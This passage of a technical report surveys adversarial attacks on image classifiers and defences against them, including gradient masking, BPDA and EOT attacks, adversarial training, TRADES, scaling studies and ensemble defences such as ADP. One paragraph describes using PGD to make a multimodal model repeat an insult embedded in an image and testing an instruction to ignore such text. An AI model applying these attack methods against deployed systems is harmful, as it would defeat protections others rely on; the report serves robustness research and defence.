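Athalye and colleagues tested these techniques on the nine defences accepted at the 2018 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) that claimed white-box robustness without a formal proof. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, their term for gradient masking that follows from a defence's design. They counted six of these as completely broken and the seventh, Defense-GAN, as partly broken. The table shows each defence on its own, without adversarial training.

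| Defence | Effect on the gradient | Dataset | Accuracy reported by its designers | Accuracy under the new attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | Breaks it | CIFAR-10 | 50% | 0% |
| Input transformations (Guo and colleagues) | Breaks it, randomises it or both | ImageNet | Over 60% for the strongest | 0% |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality | Breaks it | CIFAR-10 | – | 5% |
| Stochastic activation pruning | Randomises it | CIFAR-10 | – | 0% |
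| Random resizing and padding | Randomises it | ImageNet | 32.8% | 0% |
| PixelDefend | Shrinks it | CIFAR-10 | 46% | 9% |
| Defense-GAN | Shrinks it | MNIST | 96% | 55% |

The other two defences were forms of adversarial training, and their claims held up. The version by Mądry and colleagues kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 0.031 (roughly 8/255). Cascade adversarial training kept 15% at about half that budget. Its designers had claimed only 16%, because they had tested it with a strong attack.

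In the original tests, thermometer encoding combined with adversarial training scored 80% against a white-box attack that its designers had built for it, but only 67% against images transferred from another model. The white-box attack doing worse than the black-box one was already a sign of gradient masking. BPDA cut the 80% to 30%, well below what adversarial training achieves without the encoding. The network had probably learned to resist only the weak attack its designers used in training.

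The designers of random resizing dismissed averaging over many more random patterns as "computationally impossible". They attacked a small fixed set of patterns instead, and the resulting images worked only on those patterns. Using EOT, Athalye and colleagues made the classifier give their chosen wrong answer for every image in all ten of ten trials.

Local intrinsic dimensionality detects adversarial images rather than cleaning them, and its designers did not intend it as a defence. It measures how an image's hidden-layer values are spaced relative to those of its nearest neighbours. The designers had tried to evade it by gradient descent and failed, because the set of nearest neighbours changes as the image changes. However, adversarial images made without knowledge of the detector could evade it if the classifier put them in the wrong class with high confidence. These images passed as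 natural 97% of the time, compared with 98% for unmodified photographs.

### A break completed and a break repaired

Defense-GAN partly withstood attack because its search for the closest image its generator could produce was imperfect. Athalye and colleagues found adversarial images that the generator could produce exactly, with less than one and a half times the distortion needed against an undefended classifier. A perfect search would have returned these images unchanged, but the real one usually returned a slightly different image that no longer fooled the classifier. BPDA reduced the accuracy only to 55%.

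A 2019 revision of *The Robust Manifold Defense* (Jalal, Ilyas and colleagues, 2017) reported a stronger attack on Defense-GAN. The attack also searched over z, but added random noise to G(z) and averaged over the noise, so that the image would still fool the classifier after a small displacement. It reduced accuracy to 3% at the same budget, or to 5% with the settings Defense-GAN's designers recommended.

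One of the six complete breaks turned out to be faulty. Stochastic activation pruning switches off random units inside the network, mostly those with small values, and averages the outputs of many runs. Carlini left out the averaging when he rebuilt the defence for the 2018 tests, so he had to sample twice as many units as the designers specified to get normal accuracy on clean images. This weakened the defence. Dhillon and Carlini (2020), in *Erratum Concerning the Obfuscated Gradients Attack on Stochastic Activation Pruning*, found that the original attack mostly failed against the correct version. Even after more than 10,000 steps, it produced the chosen wrong answer for fewer than half of the images.

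They then noticed that images made on the plain network, with no pruning, fooled the defended one 70% of the time. This suggested a new form of BPDA that runs the defence normally but takes gradients from the plain network, and it cut accuracy to 0.1%. The earlier conclusion that the defence fails was still correct, but for two years it had been based on an attack that didn't work. Dhillon and Carlini say they would not have found the mistake if both teams had not published their code. They also warn that BPDA doesn't always work, because its gradients are wrong by design and a careless choice of stand-in often makes an attack worse.

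### Breaking gradients on purpose

Unlike most of these defences, k-Winners-Take-All (k-WTA), published in 2020, was designed to hide gradients. In its strongest version, each layer keeps only the largest 10% of its values, and its designers described the resulting discontinuities as the purpose of the design. They claimed 50.0% accuracy under attack for an adversarially trained network and 13.1% for an ordinarily trained one.

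Their tests had gaps, since the gradient attacks ran for only 20 to 40 steps with no restarts and the black-box test relied on transfer from a separately trained copy. Tramèr and colleagues first ran PGD for 400 steps. The loss fluctuated, and the attack seemed to find adversarial images by luck. They plotted the loss near a clean image and saw it jump repeatedly within a change of just 0.1% of the brightness range.

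Averaging also solves this problem. k-WTA involves no randomness, so the attacker adds random noise to the image. This cut accuracy to 0% for the ordinary network and to 0.16% for the adversarially trained one. The same type of network, a ResNet-18, reaches over 40% accuracy with adversarial training alone. As with thermometer encoding, the adversarially trained network had trained against an attack that the defence had badly weakened.

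The SecML-Torch tutorial *Defeating Noisy Gradients* reproduces the effect on five images. The network classifies all five correctly under a 100-step PGD attack that returns its last image. If the attack returns the best image it has found, three are still classified correctly, and with gradients averaged over 300 noisy copies, only one is. Five images are too few to establish a robustness figure, but they show that some of the apparent robustness came from the attack returning its last image instead of its best.

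ME-Net is a milder case, because its designers had already attacked it with BPDA. It deletes a large random share of an image's pixels, fills them in by matrix completion, and trains the classifier on the results. The designers restarted the attack many times to account for the randomness, but restarts don't help much when each step uses the gradient from a single random draw. Tramèr and colleagues averaged the gradient over 40 draws at each step. Accuracy at 8/255 fell from 35% to 15%. For the adversarially trained version it fell from 50% to 32%, again below adversarial training alone.

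Training on damaged and repaired images apparently made ME-Net's classifier slightly robust even without the preprocessing. When Tramèr and colleagues removed the preprocessing and attacked only the classifier, they could not get its accuracy below 10%, whereas an ordinarily trained network's accuracy falls to about zero under attack.

### Compression since 2025

The older cleaning steps have not recovered. *DRIFT* (2025) reports accuracy close to zero for JPEG, and for a method that combines many random transformations, once PGD or AutoAttack takes the defence into account. *GateDrain* (2026) tested preprocessing in a system where a small model on a device sends images to a larger cloud model whenever its confidence is low. The attacker tries to make it send everything, which runs up the operator's costs. All twelve preprocessing settings failed under BPDA and EOT, with the device sending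 at least 99.8% of the attacked images to the cloud. (This measures forwarding, not accuracy.)

Attackers may not even need access to the cleaning step. In *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) computed adversarial images against a simplified diffusion purifier, which cleans images with a generative model. At 4/255, the same images fooled a classifier behind JPEG compression 82.2% of the time. The researchers also explain that BPDA with the identity works on JPEG and simple filters because these return something close to their input, but not on diffusion models, which change even clean images substantially.

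Compression can even help an attacker who alters the image after it has been compressed. Evans, Jandu and colleagues (2026), in *Compression as an Adversarial Amplifier Through Decision Space Reduction*, report that a CIFAR-100 classifier's accuracy under FGSM was 23.4% on ordinary images and 8.5% on images already compressed with JPEG. They argue that compression discards information and so brings images closer to a decision boundary. Some of the difference may arise because compression lowers accuracy even without an attack.

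Learned compressors, which are neural networks trained to store an image in few bits and rebuild it convincingly, are a more serious candidate. Räber, Plesner and colleagues (2025) tested two of them on ten easy ImageNet classes in *Human Aligned Compression for Robust Models*. At 8/255, a classifier protected by the compressor ELIC scored 98% when the attacker ignored the compressor and 28% when the gradients passed through it. With JPEG instead, the scores were 98% and 21%. The team also reported that compressing an image several times in a row made the defence much stronger.

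A few months later the same group took back the last claim. In *Keep It Real*, Räber, Aczel and colleagues (2025) compressed images with JPEG 50 times in a row and measured 67.92% accuracy when the attack computed gradients through all 50 rounds. When the attack computed them through only one round, accuracy fell to 7.10%, about the same as for compressing once, so the extra rounds had only masked the gradient.

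Their new claim is about realism. A compressor can be designed for low distortion, meaning that each rebuilt image stays close to its original, or for realism, meaning that rebuilt images as a group look like natural photographs. A realistic compressor may replace the exact leaves on a tree with plausible ones. One of the compressors they tested, CRDR, has a setting that varies realism within a single network. The table shows the accuracy of a ResNet-50 classifier on 5,000 ImageNet images under PGD with full access to the compressor.

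| CRDR setting | No attack | 4/255, 10 steps | 4/255, 400 steps | 8/255, 10 steps | 8/255, 400 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low realism | 46.1% | 16.2% | 7.7% | 8.6% | 1.5% |
| High realism | 62.0% | 36.1% | 19.2% | 24.4% | 6.5% |

JPEG scored 0.3% at 4/255 after 400 steps. The classifier does better on the high-realism images even without an attack, but that explains only part of the gap. After 400 steps at 4/255, it keeps 31% of its clean accuracy with high realism and 17% with low realism.

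Räber and colleagues suggest two reasons why realism could help. Realistic images contain fewer compression artefacts, which can themselves confuse a classifier, and the invented detail may hide the attacker's changes. The experiment supports an effect of realism, but it doesn't test the two explanations separately.

They ran several tests for gradient masking:

- They raised the budget to 16/255. CRDR then failed almost completely under 400 steps, as it should if its gradients are usable. An older compressor called Hyperprior still scored 77.8%, and replacing its gradients with random noise made almost no difference, so its gradients were worthless.
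- They used BPDA with a second network trained to imitate the compressor. At 8/255 this reduced Hyperprior to 0.02%. Against realistic CRDR it did slightly worse than the true gradients.
- They measured how rough the loss is around an image. It was about six times rougher with CRDR than without it, but no rougher at high realism than at low.
- They took gradients from CRDR at a different realism setting from the one in use. This lowered accuracy at 8/255 from 23.9% to 21.2%.

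These results make it unlikely that realism works by masking gradients, but Räber and colleagues concede that CRDR does some masking. At 16/255, the imitation network gave a stronger attack than 10 steps with the true gradients, and using gradients from the wrong setting should not help if the right ones are fully informative.

The number of attack steps matters more. Most of the study's results come from 10-step attacks, and increasing the number of steps to 400 cut the accuracy of realistic CRDR at 8/255 by almost three quarters. Accuracy was 7.5% at 200 steps and lower at 400. The long runs used only standard PGD, without the imitation network or the altered realism setting, so a stronger combination could reduce accuracy further.

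The study leaves out diffusion-based compressors, the most realistic kind, because attacking them takes too much computing time. Räber and colleagues also put CRDR in front of eleven leading ImageNet models that were already robust, and it lowered the accuracy of every one, with and without an attack.

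## Adversarial training from 2017 to 2026

Adversarial training changes the classifier's weights rather than its input, by training the network on adversarial images with their correct labels. Researchers first used one-step FGSM images, but the version that Mądry and colleagues published in 2017 uses PGD. It was one of the two defences whose claims held up in the 2018 tests of nine ICLR defences, and most of the strongest robust classifiers since then come from modified versions of it.

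Mądry and colleagues wrote the goal as a single optimisation problem:

min over θ of E[ max over δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ], with every entry of δ between −ε and +ε

The maximum is the highest loss an attacker can cause on image x with a change δ within the budget. The defender chooses the weights θ that minimise this worst-case loss, averaged over images. If the defender could get that average close to zero, almost no image would have an adversarial version within the budget for any attack to find. But nobody can compute the maximum exactly for a large network. PGD only estimates it, so the defender can make an empirical claim of robustness but cannot guarantee it.

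### The training loop

Training repeats the following steps:

1. Take a batch of training images and their labels.
2. Move each image to a random point within the budget.
3. Run PGD on each image against the network's current weights. Mądry and colleagues used seven steps of 2/255 with a budget of 8/255.
4. Compute the loss on the resulting images, using the original labels.
5. Adjust the weights to lower that loss, then throw the adversarial images away and start on the next batch.

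The attack has to start again each time because the network's weights keep changing, so an image that fooled the network earlier in training may not fool it now.

Step 5 treats the adversarial images as fixed, although they depend on the weights. Danskin's theorem justifies this if the loss is smooth and the attack finds the true maximum. Under those conditions, the gradient at the worst-case image gives a direction that lowers the worst-case loss. Neither condition quite holds for real networks, but the loss on adversarial images still fell steadily in the experiments.

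Adversarial training needs a strong attack and a large network. When Mądry and colleagues trained with FGSM at a large budget, the network learned to handle the narrow set of images that FGSM produces but had no robustness to PGD. When they trained very small networks against PGD, the networks assigned every image to the same class. A robust classifier needs a more complicated decision boundary than an ordinary one because it has to correctly classify everything in a box around each training image, not just the image itself. For CIFAR-10, they made their network ten times wider.

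### Why the original result held up

With ordinary training, the wide network classified 95.2% of unmodified CIFAR-10 images correctly. Adversarial training reduced this to 87.3%, but the network classified 45.8% correctly under a 20-step PGD attack. Mądry and colleagues called this "still far from satisfactory" and published a model for others to attack. AutoAttack later lowered the public model's accuracy under attack by only three points.

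One reason is that the defence doesn't interfere with the attacker's gradients. It adds no rounding, randomness or search, so the defended system is an ordinary network with different weights, and PGD works on it as intended. The other reason is that using several attack steps from a random start in training seems to make it much harder for the network to lower its training loss without becoming robust. With FGSM, networks did this by making the training attack fail. *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (Gowal, Qin and colleagues, 2020) reports that training with fewer than seven PGD steps often produces masked gradients unless the designer takes special care, and that using more than ten steps brought no significant improvement.

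Adversarial training can still produce gradient masking. Gowal and colleagues tested MART, a variant that treats misclassified training images differently from the rest. One large MART network had 71.08% accuracy against 20-step PGD but only 60.63% against their stronger set of attacks.

### TRADES

The best-known change to the training loss is TRADES. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, derived it from a simple identity:

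robust error = natural error + boundary error

Natural error is the share of unmodified images that the network gets wrong. Boundary error is the share that it gets right but that lie close enough to a decision boundary for an attacker to push them across. TRADES has a term for each:

L(f(x), y) + (1/λ) · max over x′ of L(f(x), f(x′))

The first term rewards correct answers on unmodified images. The second penalises differences between the network's outputs on an unmodified image x and on a nearby image x′. If the network gives a blurry photograph a 60% probability of showing a dog, the second term pushes it to give every nearby image about the same probability, whereas the loss used by Mądry and colleagues would push that probability towards 100%.

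The designer sets the balance between clean and robust accuracy by choosing 1/λ. With a small network on CIFAR-10, Zhang and colleagues measured 91.3% clean and 26.5% robust accuracy at 1/λ = 0.1, 87.0% and 44.7% at 1, and 81.7% and 50.6% at 5.

They also constructed an example in which a trade-off between accuracy and robustness is unavoidable. Points lie on a line divided into strips of width ε that alternate between "positive" and "negative". A classifier that labels every point correctly has zero robust accuracy, because an attacker can push any point into a neighbouring strip. A classifier that always answers "positive" is right half the time, with or without an attack. The example shows that a conflict is possible in principle, but it is weak evidence about photographs, because classes such as dogs and trucks don't alternate with brightness changes as small as 8/255.

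On a large network, TRADES reached 56.61% accuracy under 20-step PGD, compared with 47.04% for the earlier method. Most of this gain probably didn't come from the new loss. Gowal and colleagues trained networks with each loss using the same recipe, kept the weights from when robust accuracy peaked, and found 51.91% for TRADES and 50.80% for the original loss. Stopping early matters because robust accuracy on new images falls if training goes on too long (robust overfitting). *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026) cites a 2025 finding that TRADES masks gradients under some training settings.

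### Larger networks and more images

Extra training images have helped much more than new loss functions. Gowal and colleagues added 500,000 web photographs, labelled by an ordinary classifier, to the CIFAR-10 training set. Robust accuracy rose from 50.80% to 58.41%, and clean accuracy rose from about 85% to 91%, so the trade-off between the two isn't fixed.

From 2021, researchers also used generative models to produce millions of new CIFAR-10-style images. The table shows progress on RobustBench, a public leaderboard that runs AutoAttack on submitted models and lowers a score if someone finds a better attack. All the networks are Wide ResNets, a standard design, and the budget is 8/255 or very slightly less.

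| Year | Method | Layers and width | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Original adversarial training | 34, 10× | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| 2019 | TRADES | 34, 10× | 84.92% | 53.08% |
| 2019 | Unlabelled photographs added | 28, 10× | 89.69% | 59.53% |
| 2020 | Larger network, no extra images | 70, 16× | 85.29% | 57.14% |
| 2020 | The same, with extra photographs | 70, 16× | 91.10% | 65.87% |
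| 2021 | 100 million generated images | 70, 16× | 88.74% | 66.10% |
| 2023 | 50 million images from a better generator | 70, 16× | 93.25% | 70.69% |
| 2024 | 300 million generated images | 94, 16× | 93.68% | 73.71% |

Using a larger network also helps. The 2021 team trained three networks on 100 million generated images, and robust accuracy rose from 58.50% with 18 layers to 63.38% with 28 and 66.10% with 70. Gowal and colleagues also credit a smoother activation function and weight averaging, which keeps a running average of the weights during training.

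The 2024 model was still first on RobustBench in April 2026, and the list had no entries after 2024. The best robust accuracy on RobustBench for CIFAR-100 was only 42.66%.

The apparent gains from MeanSparse, a component that suppresses small variations in a trained network's internal values, disappeared under an adaptive attack. With MeanSparse added, the 2024 model scored 75.28% under AutoAttack, higher than the model alone. An attack that used BPDA to get gradients through the component cut this to 73.10%, slightly below the score of the same network without it. MeanSparse had also appeared to improve an earlier network from 71.07% to 72.08%, but the adaptive attack reduced the figure to 68.94%. A 2021 defence added a different kind of layer to an adversarially trained network, and its score fell from 71.28% to 64.20% once the test included images transferred from the original network.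 In all three cases, the remaining robustness seems to have come from the underlying network's adversarial training.

### How far scaling can go

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, trained the leading model in the table and estimated how much further the same approach could go. They trained networks with 6 million to 316 million parameters on 5 million to 100 million generated images of varying quality, and fitted a formula to the resulting losses:

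loss = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

Here N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training images, and E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large network and dataset. B and E both depend on how closely the generated images resemble real ones, so more realistic images also lower E.

The fit suggested that the previous record holder was too large for the amount of data it was trained on. Bartoldson and colleagues used the same amount of computing to train a network with 79 million parameters, instead of 267 million, on more images, and gained about one point. They found that, with good generated images, network size and dataset size should grow at roughly the same rate.

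The researchers predict that with further scaling, robust accuracy would level off near 90%, even with perfect images and unlimited computing. Reaching human performance, which they also put at about 90%, would take roughly 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 high-end processors. Their best model used a little over 10²¹, about a billionth as many.

To find out why there might be a ceiling, they looked at the 2,629 attacked test images that their best model got wrong. Three members of the team and GPT-4 tried to classify them. An image counted as valid if at least two of the four named the right class, or if one person did so with high confidence. By that rule, 727 were invalid. In 39% of those, the attack had made the image look like the wrong class, and most of the people made the same mistake as the network. The rest no longer showed a clear object.

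If people classified all the remaining attacked images correctly, their average accuracy on the full test set would be 90.46%, very close to the predicted ceiling. The match is weaker evidence than it looks, because one number comes from a very large extrapolation and the other from three researchers' judgments of small, blurry images. Invalid images also don't explain most of the model's errors, since with those images removed, the model scored 79.49% and people an estimated 96.46%.

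### Data and computing since 2025

Newer work has mostly tried to use data and computing better rather than simply add more. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) uses the image generator to supply up to 50 million training images for CIFAR-10, and also trains the classifier to match the generator's internal representations during adversarial training. The study reports consistent improvements on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet.

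In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025) compared 36 vision models trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images. A tenfold increase in training data was associated with a drop of about 3 percentage points in attack success rate, and a tenfold increase in parameters with a drop of about 13 points. However, the attacks were visible changes, such as coloured masks and altered styles, made without access to the model, so the results provide little evidence about robustness to PGD. Larger models also tended to be trained on more data, so the two effects are hard to separate.

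Another option is to use more compute when the model answers. McDonald, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Get Rich or Die Scaling*, tested this on models that take both images and text. They used PGD to try to make a model repeat an insult written in the image, and measured how much an instruction to ignore such text helped. For a model with extensive adversarial training, the instruction raised the attacker's loss after 300 steps from 12.4 to 21.1, which means the attack became much harder. For a model with no adversarial training, the attack succeeded despite the instruction. Across their experiments, extra compute helped mainly when the model was already fairly robust, so it seems to supplement adversarial training rather than replace it.

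### What it costs

Each PGD step requires a forward and backward pass through the network before the weights can be updated. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that the usual ten-step attack multiplies the computation per training step by nine. Using 32 of Google's TPU cores, Gowal and colleagues needed about an hour and a half to train a 28-layer network on CIFAR-10, and four hours for a 70-layer network to reach its peak performance. These times are manageable, but CIFAR-10 images are tiny, and larger images require more computation.

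On ImageNet, researchers often reduce the computation used for the attack. *Generalist++* (2025), which combines ordinary and adversarial training, used three PGD steps instead of ten and a budget of 4/255. Other methods reduce the computation needed for training on CIFAR-10. Four that RobustBench labels as fast or that aim to speed up training score between 41% and 45%, about the same as the original method but far below the current best. Models trained with single-step attacks can also lose their robustness abruptly during training, a failure called catastrophic overfitting.

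The loss of clean accuracy is easy to miss because papers on robust models seldom include an ordinary model's accuracy on the same task. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) made this comparison for all 186 adversarially trained models on RobustBench. The gaps below are averages in percentage points.

| Dataset and budget | Mean clean accuracy of robust models | Gap to the best ordinary model | Gap to an ordinary model of similar design |
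|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 87.5% | 12.0 | 7.6 |
| CIFAR-10, Euclidean length 0.5 | 91.8% | 7.7 | 3.5 |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | 66.6% | 29.5 | 17.5 |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | 73.1% | 17.9 | 8.5 |

The last column is the fairer measure of how much accuracy on ordinary images is lost to adversarial training, since the best ordinary models often have more modern designs. It is approximate, because Bunzel had to use a related design for about half of the models. On CIFAR-10, a gap of 7.6 points means roughly two and a half times as many mistakes on ordinary images. The loss has shrunk over time, and the ten most robust CIFAR-10 models are on average 5.9 points below the best ordinary one. Two systems that mix a robust network with an ordinary one keep clean accuracy above 95%, with robust accuracy of 68% to 70%.

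### Changes the network did not train on

Adversarial training mainly protects against the kind of change used in training. On MNIST, the network that Mądry and colleagues trained with a budget of 0.3 lost accuracy sharply when the attacker could slightly exceed that budget. Accuracy can fall further under other kinds of change. Talluri describes MultiRobustBench, a 2023 benchmark that tested 16 models against nine types of attack at 20 strengths. Accuracy fell below random guessing when the attacker could choose the worst combination of type and strength for each model. This is a severe standard, but Talluri's own tests of leading CIFAR-10 models also found a gap of 23.5 points between average and worst-case robustness across several types of change.

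Training on another type of image change has limited benefit. Zimmerli and colleagues fine-tuned networks on photographs overlaid with semi-transparent geometric patterns. The networks coped better with new arrangements of the shapes, but not with new colours. People identified over 93% of the photographs they saw with these overlays, even at the strongest setting.

### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing gives up some performance in return for a proof of robustness. It classifies many copies of an image with random Gaussian noise added and returns the most common answer. If a share p of the noisy copies get that answer, and the noise has standard deviation σ, then no change to the image with a Euclidean length below σ · Φ⁻¹(p) can alter the answer, where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.9, the certified length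 is about 0.32 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. For a CIFAR-10 image, that covers every attack that changes each value by up to about 1.5/255, well short of the usual 8/255. Because p is estimated by sampling, the certificate holds only with high confidence, and each one can take thousands of passes through the network. More noise can extend the certified length, but it lowers clean accuracy by hiding detail that the classifier needs. Gowal and colleagues noted in 2020 that the guarantees from certified defences did not yet match the robustness measured for adversarial training.

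## 2019–2020: ensembles trained to disagree

An adversarial image made on one network often fails on another, especially if the two networks are very different. In 2019 and 2020 several groups tried to use this as a defence by training a few networks to differ and combining their predictions. They hoped that no small change to an image would fool enough of the networks at once. Tramèr and colleagues re-tested three of these ensembles, and all three fell below 5% accuracy under attack.

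### Three models and one attacker

Suppose an attack fools each of three models on 30% of images, and the models fail independently. The attack fools exactly two of them on 3 × 0.3² × 0.7 = 18.9% of images and all three on 0.3³ = 2.7%, so a majority vote is wrong on 21.6%. With eleven such models, it is wrong on 7.8%. *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2025) proves more generally that if the members' failures on an adversarial image are independent, the chance that a majority fails falls exponentially as the ensemble grows. Similar bounds hold if the failures are weakly correlated.

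Majority voting helps only if each model usually classifies the attacked images correctly. If the attack fools each of three models independently 70% of the time, the majority is wrong 78.4% of the time, more often than a single model. A white-box attack fools an ordinary network almost every time, so a failure rate like 30% is realistic only for adversarial images made on some other model.

The bigger problem is that an attacker who knows all three models can attack them together, adding up their losses and following the gradient of the sum to search for images that all three get wrong. The models' failures are then no longer independent, because the attacker chose the image to make them coincide.

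The linear classifier from the start of this report had 3,072 weights of size 0.01, and an attack with a budget of 8/255 shifted its score by 0.96. Suppose three such classifiers have weights with unrelated signs, and each gives an image a score of 0.4 for "dog". The same attack on the first pushes its score down to −0.56 but typically moves the other two by only about 0.017, so the vote is still "dog".

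The attacker can instead move each pixel value in the direction that lowers the sum of the three scores. Each classifier's weight agrees with that direction for three quarters of the pixel values and opposes it for the rest, so each score falls by (0.75 − 0.25) × 0.96 = 0.48. All three scores end up at −0.08, and all three classifiers vote "truck". Fooling all three to the same degree takes only twice the budget of fooling one, even though the attack on one classifier didn't transfer at all. Real networks trained on the same photographs have more in common than these classifiers do. Warren He and colleagues saw something similar in 2017, when adding 20 networks raised the distortion their attack needed by only about 6%.

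### Adaptive diversity promoting

Pang, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Promoting Ensemble Diversity*, introduced the best-known defence of this kind, adaptive diversity promoting (ADP). It trains all the members together, and the ensemble's answer is the average of their class probabilities. For an image with true label y, training minimises

Σ L(Fₖ, y) − α · H(F̄) − β · log V²

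Here Fₖ is the list of class probabilities from member k, and F̄ is the average of these lists.

The first term is the sum of the members' ordinary cross-entropy losses, which rewards each member for giving the true class a high probability.

The second term rewards entropy, H(F̄) = −Σ p log p, summed over the classes. Entropy is high when the ensemble spreads its probability over many classes, so this term stops the members from becoming completely certain.

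The third term rewards disagreement about the wrong classes. Each member's probabilities for those classes, rescaled to length 1, form an arrow, and V is the volume of the box that these arrows span. V² is 0 if the arrows all point the same way, because the box is then flat, and reaches its maximum of 1 if they are at right angles.

With two members and two wrong classes, the box is a parallelogram. Suppose the image shows a dog, and one member gives "cat" 8% and "truck" 6%, while the other gives "cat" 6% and "truck" 8%. The arrows are (0.8, 0.6) and (0.6, 0.8), and V² is only 0.08. If the first member instead gives all of its remaining probability to "cat" and the second gives all of it to "truck", V² is 1. Both members can still give "dog" a high probability, so in principle this kind of disagreement doesn't reduce accuracy.

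Pang and colleagues proved that the third term has no effect without the second, the entropy term. The third term depends only on the direction of each arrow, so the members could satisfy it with vanishingly small probabilities while giving the true class almost 100%. The entropy term makes them keep some probability on the wrong classes. For three members, ten classes and the main experiments' settings (α = 2 and β = 0.5), the ideal solution has every member assign about 59% to the true class and about 14% to each of three wrong classes, with no overlap between members. The method is "adaptive" because a member can give probability to different wrong classes for different images, even of the same animal.

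The wrong classes matter because an adversarial image has to be classified as one of them. But the objective only controls the members' outputs on the training images, so one change to the pixels could still lower the probability of "dog" in all three networks. *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness* (2026) lists ADP alongside some later methods that act on the members' gradients instead.

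### What ADP appeared to achieve

Pang and colleagues tested ensembles of three small networks. On unmodified CIFAR-10 images, the ADP ensemble had a slightly lower error rate than an ordinary one (6.56% against 6.78%), although its individual members had higher error rates. Training took about 10% longer. The table shows CIFAR-10 accuracy under white-box attacks. BIM, the basic iterative method, is PGD without the random start.

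| Attack | Ordinary ensemble | Entropy term only | Full ADP |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, ε = 0.02 | 36.5% | 57.4% | 61.7% |
| BIM, ε = 0.01 | 18.5% | 44.0% | 46.6% |
| PGD, ε = 0.01 | 23.4% | 43.2% | 48.4% |
| BIM, ε = 0.02 | 6.1% | 28.2% | 31.0% |
| PGD, ε = 0.02 | 6.6% | 26.8% | 30.4% |

These budgets are small. On this scale the usual 8/255 is about 0.031, so ε = 0.01 is less than a third of it.

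Most of the apparent gain came from the entropy term. Under PGD at ε = 0.01, it accounts for about 20 of the 25 points, and the explicit reward for disagreement adds the other five. These figures don't cleanly separate the two effects, because the ensembles trained with entropy alone were also much more diverse than ordinary ones.

The gains were smaller on CIFAR-100, where accuracy under PGD at ε = 0.01 rose from 11.7% to 18.3%. Pang and colleagues also found that ADP training reduced transfer within the ensemble, so images made on one member fooled the others less often. However, as with the linear classifiers, low transfer is weak evidence of how well the ensemble resists an attack on all its members together.

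### From 48.4% to zero

Tramèr and colleagues saw no reason why ADP should mask gradients, because it changes only the training objective and the trained ensemble contains no rounding or randomness. They therefore expected standard attacks to work and looked for signs that the original attacks had stopped too early.

BIM often did better than PGD, although the two attacks differ only in their starting point. The settings probably explain this. Both attacks took ten steps of ε/10, so no pixel value could move more than ε in total. BIM starts from the original image, so a pixel value can just reach the edge of the budget if its gradient never changes sign. PGD starts from a random point, so about half of the pixel values begin on the wrong side of the original and can't reach the far edge.

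Another sign was that ADP seemed to beat adversarial training. Tramèr and colleagues compared 30.4% for ADP with 27.8% for an adversarially trained model at ε = 0.02, and thought the lead unlikely to be real. However, the first figure is for PGD and the second for BIM. ADP led by 31.0% to 27.8% under BIM but trailed by 30.4% to 32.8% under PGD. The sign was therefore weaker than they suggested, though it would still be surprising for a defence that never trains on adversarial images to come so close to one that does.

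The ordinary ensemble's score was also suspicious. The ensemble had no defence, yet it kept 23.4% accuracy under PGD at ε = 0.01, which allows changes of up to two and a half brightness levels. Carlini and Wagner had fooled an ordinary CIFAR-10 network with changes that were typically smaller than one level.

The large number of attacks in the original tests gave little extra assurance. BIM, PGD and a version of BIM with momentum are so similar that if one fails, the others probably will too.

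Tramèr and colleagues attacked the trained ensemble that Pang and colleagues had released, strengthening the attack in stages while keeping the budget at ε = 0.01.

| Attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original PGD, ten steps of ε/10 | 48.4% |
| Steps three times as large | 26% |
| 50 steps | 20% |
| 250 steps | 10% |
| 250 steps, three runs per image | 7% |
| Boundary-following attack added | 5% |
| Boundary-following attack repeated | 0% |

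Changing only PGD's step size removed nearly half of the apparent robustness. Running the attack for more than 250 steps made no further difference, so it had converged by then.

The last few images required the Brendel and Bethge attack. It starts from an image that the ensemble already misclassifies, here one made by PGD with a budget of 0.15, and moves along the decision boundary towards the original image. Because PGD instead starts near the original and moves outwards, the Brendel and Bethge attack can find adversarial images that PGD misses.

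*Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses* (Yao, Bielik and colleagues, 2021) confirms the result with a standard tool, AutoAttack. Under this attack at 4/255, an ADP ensemble stayed correct on only 4.14% of the images it had originally classified correctly. The paper's own program, which searches for a good combination of attack, loss and settings, lowered this to 3.94%. A general attack was enough to break ADP, provided it ran for long enough.

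Pang and colleagues also combined ADP with adversarial training and reported that accuracy rose from 32.8% to 36.2% under PGD at ε = 0.02. The attack used the same ten small steps, so this result doesn't show whether ADP adds anything to adversarial training.

### Error-correcting output codes

ADP trains every member on the same task, whereas Verma and Swami (2019), in *Error Correcting Output Codes Improve Probability Estimation and Adversarial Robustness*, gave the members different tasks, using an idea from telecommunications. If some bits may arrive wrong, a sender can use codewords that differ from each other in many places, so that a codeword received with a few errors is still closer to the one sent than to any other.

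An ordinary classifier has one output per class. The ideal output for "dog" is a 1 in the dog position and 0 everywhere else, so the ideal outputs for any two classes differ in only two positions. Verma and Swami instead gave each class a codeword of 16, 32 or 64 bits from a Hadamard matrix, a table of +1s and −1s in which any two rows differ in exactly half their positions. With 32 bits, "dog" and "truck" differ in 16 places, and the nearest codeword is still correct after up to seven errors.

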